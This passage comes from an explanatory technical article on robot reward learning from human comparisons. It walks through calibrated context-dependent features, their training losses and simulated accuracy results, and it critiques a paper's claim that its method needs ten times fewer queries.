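The probability of picking B has the same form, with A and B exchanged. If $\delta$ is 0, the "equal" answer disappears and the ordinary formula remains. The simulations use a $\delta$ of 1. If A's reward is higher by 1, a simulated person who has to choose picks B, the wrong answer, 27% of the time. With the "equal" option, the simulated person picks A 50% of the time, says "equal" 38% of the time and picks B 12% of the time. For any pair, a positive $\delta$ always makes a wrong answer less likely. The simulations therefore show what would happen if people used the "equal" option this way, but not that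 people do use it this way.

In a separate, more informative test, Bıyık and colleagues compared a robot that learned from the "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using these answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks but made very little difference in the abstract system. So in three of the four tasks, the benefit did not come only from having fewer wrong answers.

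Some evidence suggests that people use such an option where one would expect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the estimated margin of victory. Among the closest matches, the median tie rate was 21.1%. But these voters judged overall quality, so their votes provide little evidence of how people would use the option for a single feature.

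#### What "equal" conceals

An "equal" answer also hides small differences. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), simulated people sorted options into ranked levels and indicated the gaps between the levels. When they treated options as tied if their true values differed by less than 0.10, one measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.418 to 0.335 for one learning method and from 0.354 to 0.285 for another. The paper calls this loss moderate and attributes it to the gaps that the ties leave out.

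How much a robot loses depends on how large a difference people overlook. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated people who said "equal" when two scores were within 0.01 of each other. The researchers tried three thresholds and chose this one, the coarsest, as the most realistic. Yet at half heat and a distance of 0.8, it corresponds to moving the hand by about 2 millimetres, if the simulator measures distance in metres. When the scores differed by 0.02, the simulated people chose wrongly 40% of the time. Real people would probably say "equal" much more readily, which would give the robot fewer wrong answers but also hide more small differences.

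"Equal" answers were less useful when the same team's robot then asked for overall preferences. The robot learned the weights better when it skipped pairs that got this answer and asked about new ones.

### Answers within a context and across contexts

A robot at a hot stove can move its hand but usually can't choose how hot the stove is. All its options share the same heat, so its choice depends only on how the calibrated feature varies with distance at that heat. Adding 5 to every score at half heat would change the answers to questions that compare a half-heated stove with a hot one, but not what the robot does at either stove.

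If the robot only asks about pairs with the same heat, it can learn which direction is better and where further distance stops mattering. But it can't easily learn how much a given step matters compared with other features.

Under the stove formula, moving from a distance of 0.6 to 0.8 at half heat raises the score from 0.06 to 0.74. Another hypothetical owner, Carla, thinks a half-heated stove is nearly harmless. Her scores at that heat follow the same curve, rescaled to run from 0.9 to 1, so the same move raises her score from 0.906 to 0.974. She and the simulated person agree on which of any two distances is better at half heat. But if each gives stove distance a weight of 2, the move adds 1.36 to the simulated person's reward and only 0.14 to Carla's. If the move also lowers the reward for nearness to the counter by 0.4, the robot should make it for the simulated person but not for Carla.

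The robot could estimate the size of the step from how consistently each person answers, as with Ben's warm and hot stoves, but a single comparison across contexts is quicker. The robot can show a hand 0.6 from a half-heated stove and a hand 0.9 from a stove on full heat, which scores 0.61. The simulated person picks the hot stove, and Carla picks the half-heated one.

But Carla may have given that answer because she prefers a cooler stove wherever the hand is, in which case the robot should not change its behaviour at all. To check, the robot can ask her to compare the same two heats with the hand as far away as possible in both. If she says "equal", she does not prefer cooler stoves in general, and her earlier answer reflects how little harm she sees in being close to the cooler one.

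Drawing pairs at random produces mostly comparisons across contexts. Heat is continuous in the simulations, so two situations almost never share the same temperature, and with the eight levels in the user study, about one pair in eight would. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also drew the pairs for testing the learned rewards at random, so their measure of reward accuracy includes many choices between temperatures that a robot at a real stove would not face.

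The general bonus for a cooler stove affects behaviour when the robot can change the context, for example by turning the stove off, waiting until it cools, or fetching a spoon instead of a knife. With Ben's original weight of 2, switching off a hot stove while the hand is at 0.1 raises the reward by 2, which is more than any move towards the counter could earn. Ben may want the stove off, or he may still be cooking. He said only that a robot near a cold stove respects the distance better than one near a hot stove, which isn't a request to turn it off. A robot with access to the controls would need a separate feature for the cooking.

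## How the answers become a calibrated feature and a reward

After a person answers some contextual feature queries about stove distance, the robot needs a function that can score situations it has never asked about. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a small neural network for each feature to do this. They then stop updating the networks and use ordinary preference questions to find each feature's weight in the reward.

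### One network for each feature

The network for stove distance takes as input the base feature and the 23 numbers describing the whole situation. It has three layers of 32 units and produces one number, which should be higher when the robot respects the feature better. In the simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues fitted the network's adjustable parameters, about 2,900 in total, to 100 answers. They chose 100 because the error had roughly levelled off by then.

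The base feature adds no information, because a program calculates it from the same 23 numbers. The network could learn to calculate the distance from the coordinates of the hand and the stove, but it would need more answers than if it were given the distance directly. An imperfect base feature doesn't limit what the network can represent, because the network also receives the raw situation.

If a person knows that context doesn't affect a feature, the robot can skip the questions and use the base feature unchanged. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did this for two of the three features in their first experiment.

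### From an answer to a loss

Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the network's outputs instead of to rewards. If $z(s)$ is the output for situation $s$, the probability that the person picks the first situation is $P(s_1 \succ s_2) = 1/(1 + e^{-(z(s_1) - z(s_2))})$. The program records the answer as $y$, which is 1 for the first situation, 0 for the second and 0.5 for "equal". The cross-entropy loss for one answer is:

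$$\ell = -\,y \ln P(s_1 \succ s_2) - (1-y) \ln P(s_2 \succ s_1)$$

Suppose the outputs for a pair are 0.6 and 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so the model gives the first situation a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55%. The loss then depends on the answer:

| Answer | Loss | Slope of the loss | Effect of training on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 0.598 | −0.45 | widens it |
| Second situation | 0.798 | 0.55 | narrows it, then reverses it |
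| Equal | 0.698 | 0.05 | narrows it |

The slope is how fast the loss changes as the gap grows, and it determines how much the answer changes the network during training. The loss for an "equal" answer is lowest, at 0.693, when both outputs are the same. A loss of 0.698 is close to that minimum, so the answer changes the network only slightly.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore multiply the loss for "equal" answers by ten. In the example, this raises the slope from 0.05 to 0.5, about the same as for a choice. The slope still shrinks as the outputs approach each other, and is only 0.05 at a gap of 0.02.

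They also add a small penalty for large outputs. For a set $D$ of answers, the complete loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\left[\,10\sum_{\text{equal}} \ell \;+ \sum_{\text{chosen}} \ell \;+\; 0.0001 \sum_{D} \big(z(s_1)^2 + z(s_2)^2\big)\right]$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.0001 × (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.00005, which is negligible. It matters more in cases such as adding 5 to every output, which would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it makes training favour the smaller outputs. It also stops training on a single answer from widening the gap between its two outputs indefinitely, which would otherwise happen because a wider gap always lowers the loss slightly. With the penalty, the gap for one answer stops growing at about 7, where the model gives the chosen situation a 99.9% chance.

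Training makes 500 passes (epochs) through the answers and adjusts the network after each batch of up to 32. With 100 answers, that comes to about 2,000 adjustments.

#### A probable misprint

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write that the network's single output passes through a softmax function to make it positive. A softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs, so with only one output it always gives 1. Every pair would then have a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693 whatever the person answered, so the network could not learn.

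Their networks did learn, so they probably meant softplus, a function with a similar name. Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), turns any number into a positive one and keeps the numbers in the same order.

### Order and spacing

Comparisons determine the order of situations more reliably than the spacing between their scores. Suppose three positions of the hand at a hot stove have true scores of 0, 0.2 and 1. A person who never makes a mistake always picks the third over the second and the second over the first. But those answers would fit scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 just as well.

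As with Carla's half-heated stove, the spacing matters once the robot has to trade stove distance against something else. Changing the weight cannot fix the wrong spacing, because the weight scales the whole feature by the same factor.

As with Ben's answers at two temperatures, the learning procedure infers spacing from how often the person makes mistakes. The simulated people have a consistency multiplier (noise parameter) of 20, so they choose correctly 98% of the time when the true scores differ by 0.2. The procedure assumes a noise parameter of 1, so it would attribute that success rate to a gap of 4. With enough answers, all the gaps would come out 20 times too large, which would be harmless because rescaling the outputs would correct it.

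Large differences are harder to learn. A simulated person makes about one mistake in 22,000 answers when the scores differ by 0.5, and even fewer when they differ by 1, so no practical number of questions could distinguish the two cases directly. The robot has to infer large differences by adding up small ones, and few of the pairs in a random set of 100 are close enough to help. Where close pairs are missing, the learned spacing depends largely on the network's settings.

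Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measured the squared error of the learned features on 2,000 test situations and found that it did not always get close to zero, because comparisons provide order but not absolute values. The smoother simulated rules, such as those for cup angle and laptop distance, were easier to learn than the one for distance to a person.

### Rescaling the outputs

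After training, the program rescales the outputs using the lowest and highest values it saw during training:

$$\hat\phi(s) = \frac{z(s) - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

The result, $\hat\phi$, is the calibrated feature that the reward uses. The rescaling has to come after training. If the outputs had to stay between 0 and 1 during training, no two could differ by more than 1, and the model could never assign any answer a probability above 73%.

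Suppose Dora and Emil share the true scores of 0, 0.2 and 1. Both give stove distance a weight of 2 and nearness to the counter a weight of 1. Dora's noise parameter is 20 and Emil's is 5, so he makes more mistakes. With unlimited answers and no penalty on large outputs, a robot that assumes a noise parameter of 1 would learn:

| | Raw outputs (lowest set to 0) | Calibrated feature | Learned stove weight | Learned counter weight |
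|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0, 4, 20 | 0, 0.2, 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Emil | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 0.2, 1 | 10 | 5 |

The calibrated features are identical, and the difference in consistency now appears in the weights. Both of Dora's weights are 20 times their true size, and both of Emil's are five times theirs. The ratio between the two weights, which determines what the robot should do, is 2 for both people.

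If the program skipped the rescaling, Dora's stove weight would be 2, because her raw outputs already include the factor of 20. Her counter weight would still be 20, because nearness to the counter is a base feature that runs from 0 to 1. The robot would make the same choices, but anyone reading the weights would think that she cares ten times as much about the counter as about the stove. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) normalises its learned features so that the weights show relative importance.

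After rescaling, a weight measures the importance of going from the worst situation in the training data to the best. That range depends on which situations the robot asked about. In the simulated rule for carrying a block, holding the heaviest block at the maximum height scores 0, and holding a half-weight block there scores 0.375. If the training data contained nothing heavier than the half-weight block, the program would stretch the range from 0.375 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1, and a true weight of 1 would become 0.625. The heaviest block at the maximum height should then score −0.6, but the network would have to extrapolate to produce that score.

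### Fitting the weights

With the networks frozen, the robot asks reward preference queries and fits the usual weighted sum, using calibrated features instead of base features. The fitting again uses the Bradley–Terry formula and cross-entropy, but now applies them to whole rewards. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 1 for stove distance and 1 for nearness to the counter. In situation A, the calibrated stove distance is 1 and nearness to the counter is 0.2. In situation B, they are 0.24 and 0.9. The rewards are 1.20 and 1.14, so the model predicts a 51.5% chance that the person picks A. If the person does pick A, training raises the stove weight and lowers the counter weight, because A has the higher stove value and the lower counter value.

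Freezing the networks leaves only three weights to learn from the preference answers. If the three networks weren't frozen, training could also change their almost 9,000 parameters, and five or ten answers are far too few to set that many. The preference answers would also alter the calibrated features, mixing the person's priorities back into the saliency. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tried both versions, and the frozen one consistently gave more accurate rewards, especially with few answers.

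This stage uses 200 epochs, no penalty on large rewards and a learning rate of 0.01, which controls the size of each adjustment. If some set of weights fits all the answers, multiplying those weights by a large enough number lowers the loss further, so the loss doesn't limit their growth, but the short training does. With ten answers there is one adjustment per epoch, and the optimiser, Adam, typically changes each weight by no more than about 0.01 at a time. A weight can therefore move by roughly 2 in total, so Dora's would not get anywhere near 40 after so few answers. If all the weights are too small by the same factor, the robot's choices stay the same.

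In their tests, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues combined the calibrated features in a weighted sum so that each weight keeps its usual meaning as a trade-off. The features could also be combined in other ways, and they note that the weights could come from demonstrations or physical corrections instead of comparisons.

### Learning what to ignore

The network's input doesn't mark which parts of the situation are context, so the network has to learn to ignore most of the 23 numbers. In the simulations, the laptop, the stove and the person stay in the same places, so nine of the numbers never change. Of the other 14, the hand's two horizontal coordinates and the stove's heat are relevant to stove distance. The remaining 11 are the hand's height, the nine numbers for its orientation and the weight of the block.

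Random pairs vary all eleven numbers, which helps the network learn that they are irrelevant, but with only 100 answers, chance correlations are likely. If the numbers varied independently, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them correlated with the answers by 0.15 or more in either direction. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's parameters and should weaken accidental effects that the answers support only slightly.

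The fixed positions of the objects could hide a different error. Because the stove never moves, the hand's coordinates are enough to determine its distance from the stove. A network that relied on the coordinates instead of the base feature could answer every training question correctly but make errors if someone moved the stove. Supplying the distance as an input makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The simulated tests could not detect it because they place the objects where they were in training.

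### Where the learned features fell short

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues plotted the learned features at thousands of hand positions and found that they captured the broad patterns. A block's height mattered more as the block got heavier, and distance to a person mattered more as the utensil got sharper. The researchers also saw two kinds of failure.

The first failure affected empty cups as well as stoves that are off. The network did not learn that laptop distance is irrelevant when the cup is empty, and random sampling almost never produces an empty cup either. The simulated rule for the cup jumps even more sharply than the one for the stove. With the hand at a distance of 0.1 from the laptop, an empty cup scores 1 and a cup 1% full scores 0. Most people would probably consider a few drops of coffee nearly harmless, so this part of the failure may be less common with real answers.

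The second failure was a collapse when the cup was full. The network gave low scores to almost every position, including those at the far edge of the robot's reach that should have scored higher. If $\phi$ is the distance from the laptop and $c$ is the fullness of the cup, both from 0 to 1, the simulated rule for a cup that isn't empty and a distance below 1 is:

$$f(\phi, c) = \min\big(\max(2\phi^2 + 1.5(c-1)^2 - 1.5,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

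The score is always 1 at the maximum distance. With a full cup, it stays at 0 until the distance reaches about 87% of the maximum, climbs to 0.5 just before the maximum, and then jumps to 1.

If distance and fullness were spread evenly, fewer than three random pairs in a hundred would include a cup at least 90% full at a distance between 0.87 and 1. About 68% of situations would score exactly 0, so in about 46% of pairs both situations would score 0 and the simulated person would call them equal. With their weight multiplied by ten, "equal" answers would carry almost nine-tenths of the weight in the loss. That emphasis should help the network learn where a feature is flat, but it may also have flattened the small region where the feature should rise. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage and don't discuss this possibility.

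Besides active questioning and dense data from a single context, they suggest data augmentation, which creates extra training examples from existing ones. For example, a program could rotate the robot's hand in each scene and keep the person's answer about stove distance. But someone would have to specify that orientation is irrelevant, which the network is supposed to learn. For the dense data, they point to feature traces, a method Bobu and colleagues developed for teaching the features themselves.

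### Where base features come from

The procedure starts from base features that a person can understand, because the robot has to name one in each question. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Some are distances. Another measures how much a utensil points at a person by comparing the utensil's direction with the direction from the hand to the person. It equals 1 when the utensil points straight at the person and −1 when it points directly away. The cup angle is a single entry in the matrix that describes the hand's orientation, which works only because the cup's upright direction lines up with one axis of the hand.

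Few kitchen robot owners could write either of these. Bobu and colleagues add that even experts often need trial and error to define a complex feature and cannot list in advance everything that might matter.

#### Feature traces

In a feature trace, the person guides the robot from a situation where a feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Bobu and colleagues chose traces over asking for a feature value at each position because people are unreliable at giving precise numbers for features.

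Every situation in a trace should have a higher value than the ones after it, so a single trace provides many comparisons. A trace of 50 situations contains 1,225 ordered pairs, so a person who makes only ten movements, one per trace, provides 12,250. The method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value, which adds 90 "equal" pairs. The ordered pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 12,250 separate answers would.

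A neural network then learns the feature from these pairs with the same kind of loss, including a separate weight for the "equal" pairs. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues took their comparison model from this work, and Bobu co-wrote both papers.

Traces could fill in the gap near the edge of the robot's reach. A person could keep the fullness of the cup constant and guide the hand away from the laptop, recording dozens of situations in the region that random pairs mostly missed. But the assumption about equal starting and ending values would need to change, because a trace near an empty cup should have the same value from start to finish, while a trace near a full one should not. Bobu and colleagues let people mark the start and end of a trace with percentages of the full range, which might be enough. The robot would still need comparisons between contexts to line up the traces.

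Their robot can also detect when it lacks a feature. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't measure, so it asks for traces.

Bobu and colleagues tested the teaching method on non-experts in an online study with a simulated arm, because the pandemic prevented them from using a physical one. The participants taught useful features, but when rewards were built entirely from those features, the method's advantage over learning rewards directly from the raw situation was less clear.

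#### Features written by a language model

A language model can supply features without anyone moving the robot to define them. In ALGAE, the method introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a person first demonstrates a task, such as watering a plant. The robot plans its own best movement under its current reward, and the program gives a language model both movements and a description of the task and surroundings. The model identifies the feature most likely to explain the difference, such as the height of the watering can above the pot, and writes code to calculate it.

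The robot then learns weights for the enlarged set of features from the demonstrations and plans again. If its movement still differs too much from the person's, the program prompts the language model for another feature. Adding one at a time is meant to avoid filling the reward with features that don't matter.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the language model. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a coffee cup without passing over a laptop, working from 97 numbers that described each situation. After the researchers moved the goal to a new place, the robot's movements scored 0.90 on a scale from 0, the worst possible movement, to 1, the best.

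Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as finding and defining missing features without any human input, but it still depends on people for the demonstrations. The stopping rule in the simulations also relied on comparing movements on the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is doing what that person wants.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest using language models to write the base features for their method. Mistakes in the code might do less damage there than in ALGAE, because each calibrated feature also receives the raw situation as input and can learn to correct a badly measured distance. An omitted feature would be harder to fix. If the model left out the distance to the laptop, the robot would not ask about it, and answers about the stove would not reveal the omission.

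## Why fewer preference comparisons are needed, and how many fewer in simulation

Suppose Ben's robot has learned calibrated features for the hand's distance from the stove, its distance from a person, and how much a utensil points at that person. If Ben's priorities change, the robot has to find three new weights. With the same number of answers from Ben, a robot without these features has to learn the reward as a function of the whole situation, which is described by 23 numbers in the simulated scenes.

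### Three weights or a whole function

If Ben answers ten reward preference queries and never picks "equal", there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, but a weighted sum of three features can match at most 92 of them. Each question splits the possible weights into those that favour A and those that favour B, and ten such splits produce at most 92 groups.

There are 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten comparisons, and three weights can match fewer than one in ten of those sets. If three weights match all ten of Ben's answers, they will therefore probably predict his eleventh. A large neural network can match almost any set, so matching Ben's ten answers is weak evidence that it will predict his eleventh, unless earlier training has already steered it towards sensible rewards.

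Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their method with shared networks that summarise a situation in seven numbers. With one weight for each number, a reward could match up to 932 of the 1,024 sets. The new reward in the version they reported was more flexible, because it came from a small network with about 290 parameters on top of the seven numbers, and training could also adjust the roughly 3,100 parameters that produce them.

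Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference, though. The shared network starts from values that worked for earlier tasks. With the settings that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used, training on ten answers typically moves each parameter by no more than about 0.05. The network therefore keeps much of what it learned before, and its success depends heavily on how useful that earlier learning was.

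Pinning down even three weights takes more than a few answers. The simulations use 125 combinations of true weights, but some are doubles of others and rank situations identically, which leaves 98 distinct rankings plus the case where all three weights are zero. Five answers can sort the possible weights into at most 22 groups, so they can get close to the right ranking but cannot single it out.

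### A known error rate

Bower and Balzano proved how fast the estimated weights approach the true ones in a model that includes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features. If $d$ is the number of weights and $m$ the number of comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert \;\le\; C\,\frac{e^{b}}{\lambda}\,\sqrt{\frac{(\beta^2 d + \beta\sqrt{d})\,\ln(4d/\delta)}{m}}$$

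The left side is the distance between the estimated and true weights, and $C$ is a constant. The largest possible difference on any single feature is $\beta$, which is 1 for features that run from 0 to 1. The largest reward gap between any two situations is $b$.

The remaining quantity, $\lambda$, measures how well the pairs separate the features from each other. Suppose the laptop stands right next to the stove. Moving the hand away from one also moves it away from the other, so the robot can learn that Ben wants the hand kept at a distance, but not from which object. Then $\lambda$ is close to zero and the bound is very large. $\lambda$ is also small if a feature rarely differs within a pair, as with the calibrated laptop distance in the cup scenes.

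The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner knows the features exactly.
- People answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward that is a weighted sum of those features.
- The learner draws pairs independently and at random, and the number of comparisons exceeds a minimum that depends on the features.
- The differences between situations cover every combination of features, which makes $\lambda$ greater than zero.
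- The learner considers only weights that keep every reward gap within $b$.

The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Bower and Balzano checked this rate with simulated people who judged each pair on one of ten features. Beyond the smallest samples, each doubling of the comparisons cut the error by about 30%, as expected. The error stayed well below the bound.

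For a given error, the required number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of weights. At a $\delta$ of 0.05, and if $\lambda$ and $b$ stayed the same, a perfect seven-number representation would need roughly 2.4 times as many comparisons as three perfect calibrated features.

The bound is too large to predict actual query counts in these simulations. Dora has weights of 2 and 1 and a noise parameter of 20, so her largest reward gap is 60 once the learned weights include that factor. The bound then contains $e^{60}$, a number with 27 digits. It is so large because the theorem measures error in the exact size of the weights, and someone who almost never makes a mistake reveals very little about size. The robot only needs the ratios of the weights. If people made no mistakes, the share of pairs that the robot orders wrongly would shrink roughly in proportion to $d/m$, apart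 from a logarithmic factor, so halving that share would take about twice as many answers.

Bower and Balzano also showed that their bound requires more comparisons to order two items correctly when the items' rewards are closer. The number grows with the inverse square of the reward gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. Many of a robot's remaining errors should therefore involve situations the person values almost equally.

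The same reasoning applies to other kinds of feedback. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from demonstrations, assuming it is linear in known features. Their error rate doesn't depend on how many environments they can ask the demonstrator to work in.

### Spreading the cost over later rewards

Calibration is worthwhile only if the robot uses the result more than once. At 100 contextual feature queries per feature, three features require 300 answers before the robot asks about preferences. Each new reward then takes five or ten more answers.

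The obvious alternative is to learn a separate reward for each context. For the 32 combinations of stove heat and utensil sharpness, at ten answers each, that takes 320 answers for every new set of priorities. Using ten answers per new reward for the calibrated features as well, the totals are:

| Sets of priorities taught | Calibrated features | Separate reward for each context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 320 |
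| 2 | 320 | 640 |
| 10 | 400 | 3,200 |

The two methods cost about the same for the first set of priorities, and almost all the saving comes afterwards. More generally, if the robot learns $K$ sets of priorities in $C$ contexts, calibration needs fewer answers when:

$$300 + 10K < 10\,CK, \quad\text{or}\quad C > 1 + \frac{30}{K}$$

A household that changes its priorities ten times would benefit if there were five contexts, but one that never changes them would need more than 31 to benefit. If the stove is always on full heat and the utensil is always the same knife, the 300 answers are wasted.

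The figure of 320 is probably too high, because neighbouring levels of heat could share a reward. The figure of 300 falls by 100 for each feature that doesn't depend on context and rises by 100 for each new feature that does. The robot can keep its existing features when a new one is added, whereas a shared network has no equivalent way to add one feature without changing the others.

Calibrating three features would take about half an hour at the rate the researchers told participants to expect, 8 to 10 minutes per hundred queries. That seems acceptable for a robot someone will keep for years, but less so if everyone in the household has to do it.

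### The simulated comparison

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Jaco robot arm in three tabletop settings. Each has three features, and two of the 23 numbers describing a situation are the true context:

| Setting | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Block | height above the table, stove distance, laptop distance | block weight, stove heat |
| Cup | cup angle, stove distance, laptop distance | cup fullness, stove heat |
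| Utensil | pointing at the person, stove distance, distance to the person | utensil sharpness, stove heat |

Each setting had 10,000 situations, generated by moving the hand to random positions within reach and drawing the context at random. In each of six random splits (seeds), 80% of the situations were used for training and 20% for testing. Reward accuracy was measured for each seed on 1,000 test pairs, excluding pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.01 or less. Random guessing would score 50%.

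In one experiment, a single feature depended on context and the other two were exactly the base features. The researchers ran this experiment for each of the three features in each of the three settings, for nine conditions in total. In the other experiment, all three features depended on context, which added one condition per setting. In each of the twelve conditions, they taught the robot ten rewards that were not used in pre-training.

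#### The shared networks

The baselines adapt *Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022), by Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues. Each training task has its own reward head, which puts different weights on the seven shared numbers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained versions with 10, 25 and 50 heads on ordinary preference answers. They also trained a version with a single head, for a simulated person who gives all three features a weight of 1.

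To learn a new reward, the robot replaces the old heads with a new one and asks reward preference queries. Unlike the calibrated networks, the shared network usually did better if it kept training at this stage, at least when there were more than about ten answers.

The method and the baselines had the same number of pre-training queries, 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. Baselines with several heads have to divide their answers between tasks, so 100 queries give each of 10 heads ten answers but each of 50 heads only two. This probably explains why the single-head and 10-head versions usually did best with 100 queries, while the 10-head and 25-head versions did best with 300.

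With real people, those training tasks would also require different priorities, but Ben has only one set at a time. To train ten heads, the robot would have to question ten people or ask Ben to pretend, whereas it can calibrate its features with Ben alone.

The comparison of reward accuracy uses equal budgets, so it also doesn't account for the reuse of calibrated features. The same three calibrated features, which require 300 answers, cover all four conditions in a setting. A shared network needs new pre-training for each condition, which requires 600 answers in total.

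#### The gap in accuracy

These are five of the twelve conditions, including those with the largest and smallest gaps at five queries:

| Setting and context-dependent features | Calibrated features, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated features, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.841 | 0.698 |
| Block, all three | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.773 |
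| Cup, all three | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.824 | 0.726 |
| Utensil, pointing | 0.802 | 0.743 | 0.825 | 0.772 |
| Utensil, all three | 0.793 | 0.754 | 0.823 | 0.775 |

Calibrated features gave higher accuracy in all twelve conditions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report gains of "up to 15%", meaning percentage points. In the block setting with stove distance, calibrated features raise accuracy after five queries from 65.3% to 80.2%, a gain of 14.9 points, or 23% in relative terms. The share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 34.7% to 19.8%, a drop of more than two-fifths. In the utensil setting with all three features, accuracy rises by 3.9 points, and the share of pairs in the wrong order falls by about a sixth.

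All three settings use the same rule for how heat affects stove distance. But when only that feature depended on context, the lead at five queries was 14.9 points with the block, 9.4 with the cup and 12.2 with the utensil. The size of the lead therefore depends on the other features in the reward, and three hand-made settings are a small sample to generalise from.

The smaller leads are also hard to judge. The printed accuracies have no error margins, and the margins in the plots show variation between seeds but not between rewards, because the researchers averaged over the ten test rewards before computing them. A different ten rewards might noticeably change a lead of 3.9 points.

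#### Why the lead narrows

At five queries, calibrated features lead the best baseline by an average of 11.7 points over the nine conditions with one context-dependent feature, and by 6.6 points over the three conditions where every feature depends on context. Their average accuracy is 80% in both experiments, while the best baseline's rises from 68% to 74%. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that calibrated features struggle when the robot has to combine several of them.

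The most likely reason is the pre-training budget. Each calibrated feature learns from 100 answers in both experiments, while a shared network gets 100 in the first and 300 in the second. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also point out that the larger budget gives each head more data. Since the budget and the number of context-dependent features changed together, the experiments cannot separate their effects. Rerunning the first experiment with 300 pre-training queries for the baselines would help separate them.

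The calibrated rewards improved only slowly with more preference answers. On average across the twelve conditions, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 20% after five queries to 16% after ten. A larger drop would be expected if the only problem were finding three weights from nearly error-free answers. Errors in the calibrated features are probably part of the reason. With the networks frozen, no number of preference queries can correct a laptop feature that is wrong for full cups, whereas a shared network can keep improving.

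Accurate rewards also don't guarantee good behaviour. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards order pairs correctly, but not how a robot moves when it plans with them. A robot whose learned reward is 80% accurate could be harmless if the mistakes are all between positions the person finds almost equally good, but dangerous if they cluster around a hot stove.

### The claim of ten times fewer queries

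Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write in their abstract that their method needs a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same reward accuracy. They don't state that accuracy or how many queries each method needed. They print numbers only for 5 and 10 queries.

In every condition, calibrated features were more accurate after 5 queries than the best baseline was after 10, so the saving is more than twofold. These results don't show a tenfold saving, which would mean that the baselines need about 50 queries to match the accuracy of calibrated features after 5.

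A rough extrapolation suggests that a tenfold saving in queries is plausible in some conditions. In the block setting with stove distance, the best baseline improved by 4.5 points between 5 and 10 queries. If every further doubling added 4.5 points, it would reach 80.2% after about 50 queries, which matches the tenfold figure. In the utensil setting with all three features, the same calculation gives 18 queries, a 3.6-fold saving. The median saving across the twelve conditions is about sevenfold, and in five of them it is at least ninefold.

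These estimates are fragile. In the cup setting with all three features, the best baseline improved by only 1.2 points, so the calculation gives more than 1,000 queries. Learning curves usually flatten, so the baselines could need more queries than a straight-line estimate gives. But adjusting the shared network starts to help as answers accumulate, so they could also need fewer. The ratio also depends on the target accuracy, and there would be no reduction in queries at an accuracy that frozen calibrated features can't reach.

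#### Counting every answer

The claim covers only the queries for a new reward. Both sides have already used the same number of pre-training queries, and including them makes the saving much smaller at first. Suppose pre-training takes 300 queries, and each new reward takes 5 with calibrated features and 50 with a shared network:

| New rewards | Calibrated features | Shared network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
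| 1 | 305 | 350 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 350 | 800 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 800 | 5,300 | 6.6 |

A person who teaches one reward would answer 13% fewer questions. After ten rewards, they would have answered less than half as many as they otherwise would. The reduction approaches tenfold only after hundreds of rewards. A single household is unlikely to teach that many, but a manufacturer might if customers could share the calibrated features.

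Counting later queries separately is still reasonable, because someone could calibrate the robot before it reaches the kitchen, and its owner may care only about how long the robot takes to adjust to a new preference. But readers could easily mistake "ten times fewer preference queries" for ten times less work in total.

### Advantages built into the comparison

The simulated people fit the proposed method unusually well. Their true reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, the same form the robot assumes, and they answer questions about stove distance using only the true rule for stove distance. A shared network can represent the same rewards but has to learn their structure. If real people value situations as wholes, or let the laptop influence their answers about the stove, calibrated features would lose more performance than the baselines. This fit may be the method's largest advantage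 in simulation, and its effect can't be measured without real people.

#### The missing comparison

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues don't say whether the shared networks received the hand-written base features as well as the raw numbers. If the networks received only the raw numbers, they had to learn both what distance is and how heat affects it.

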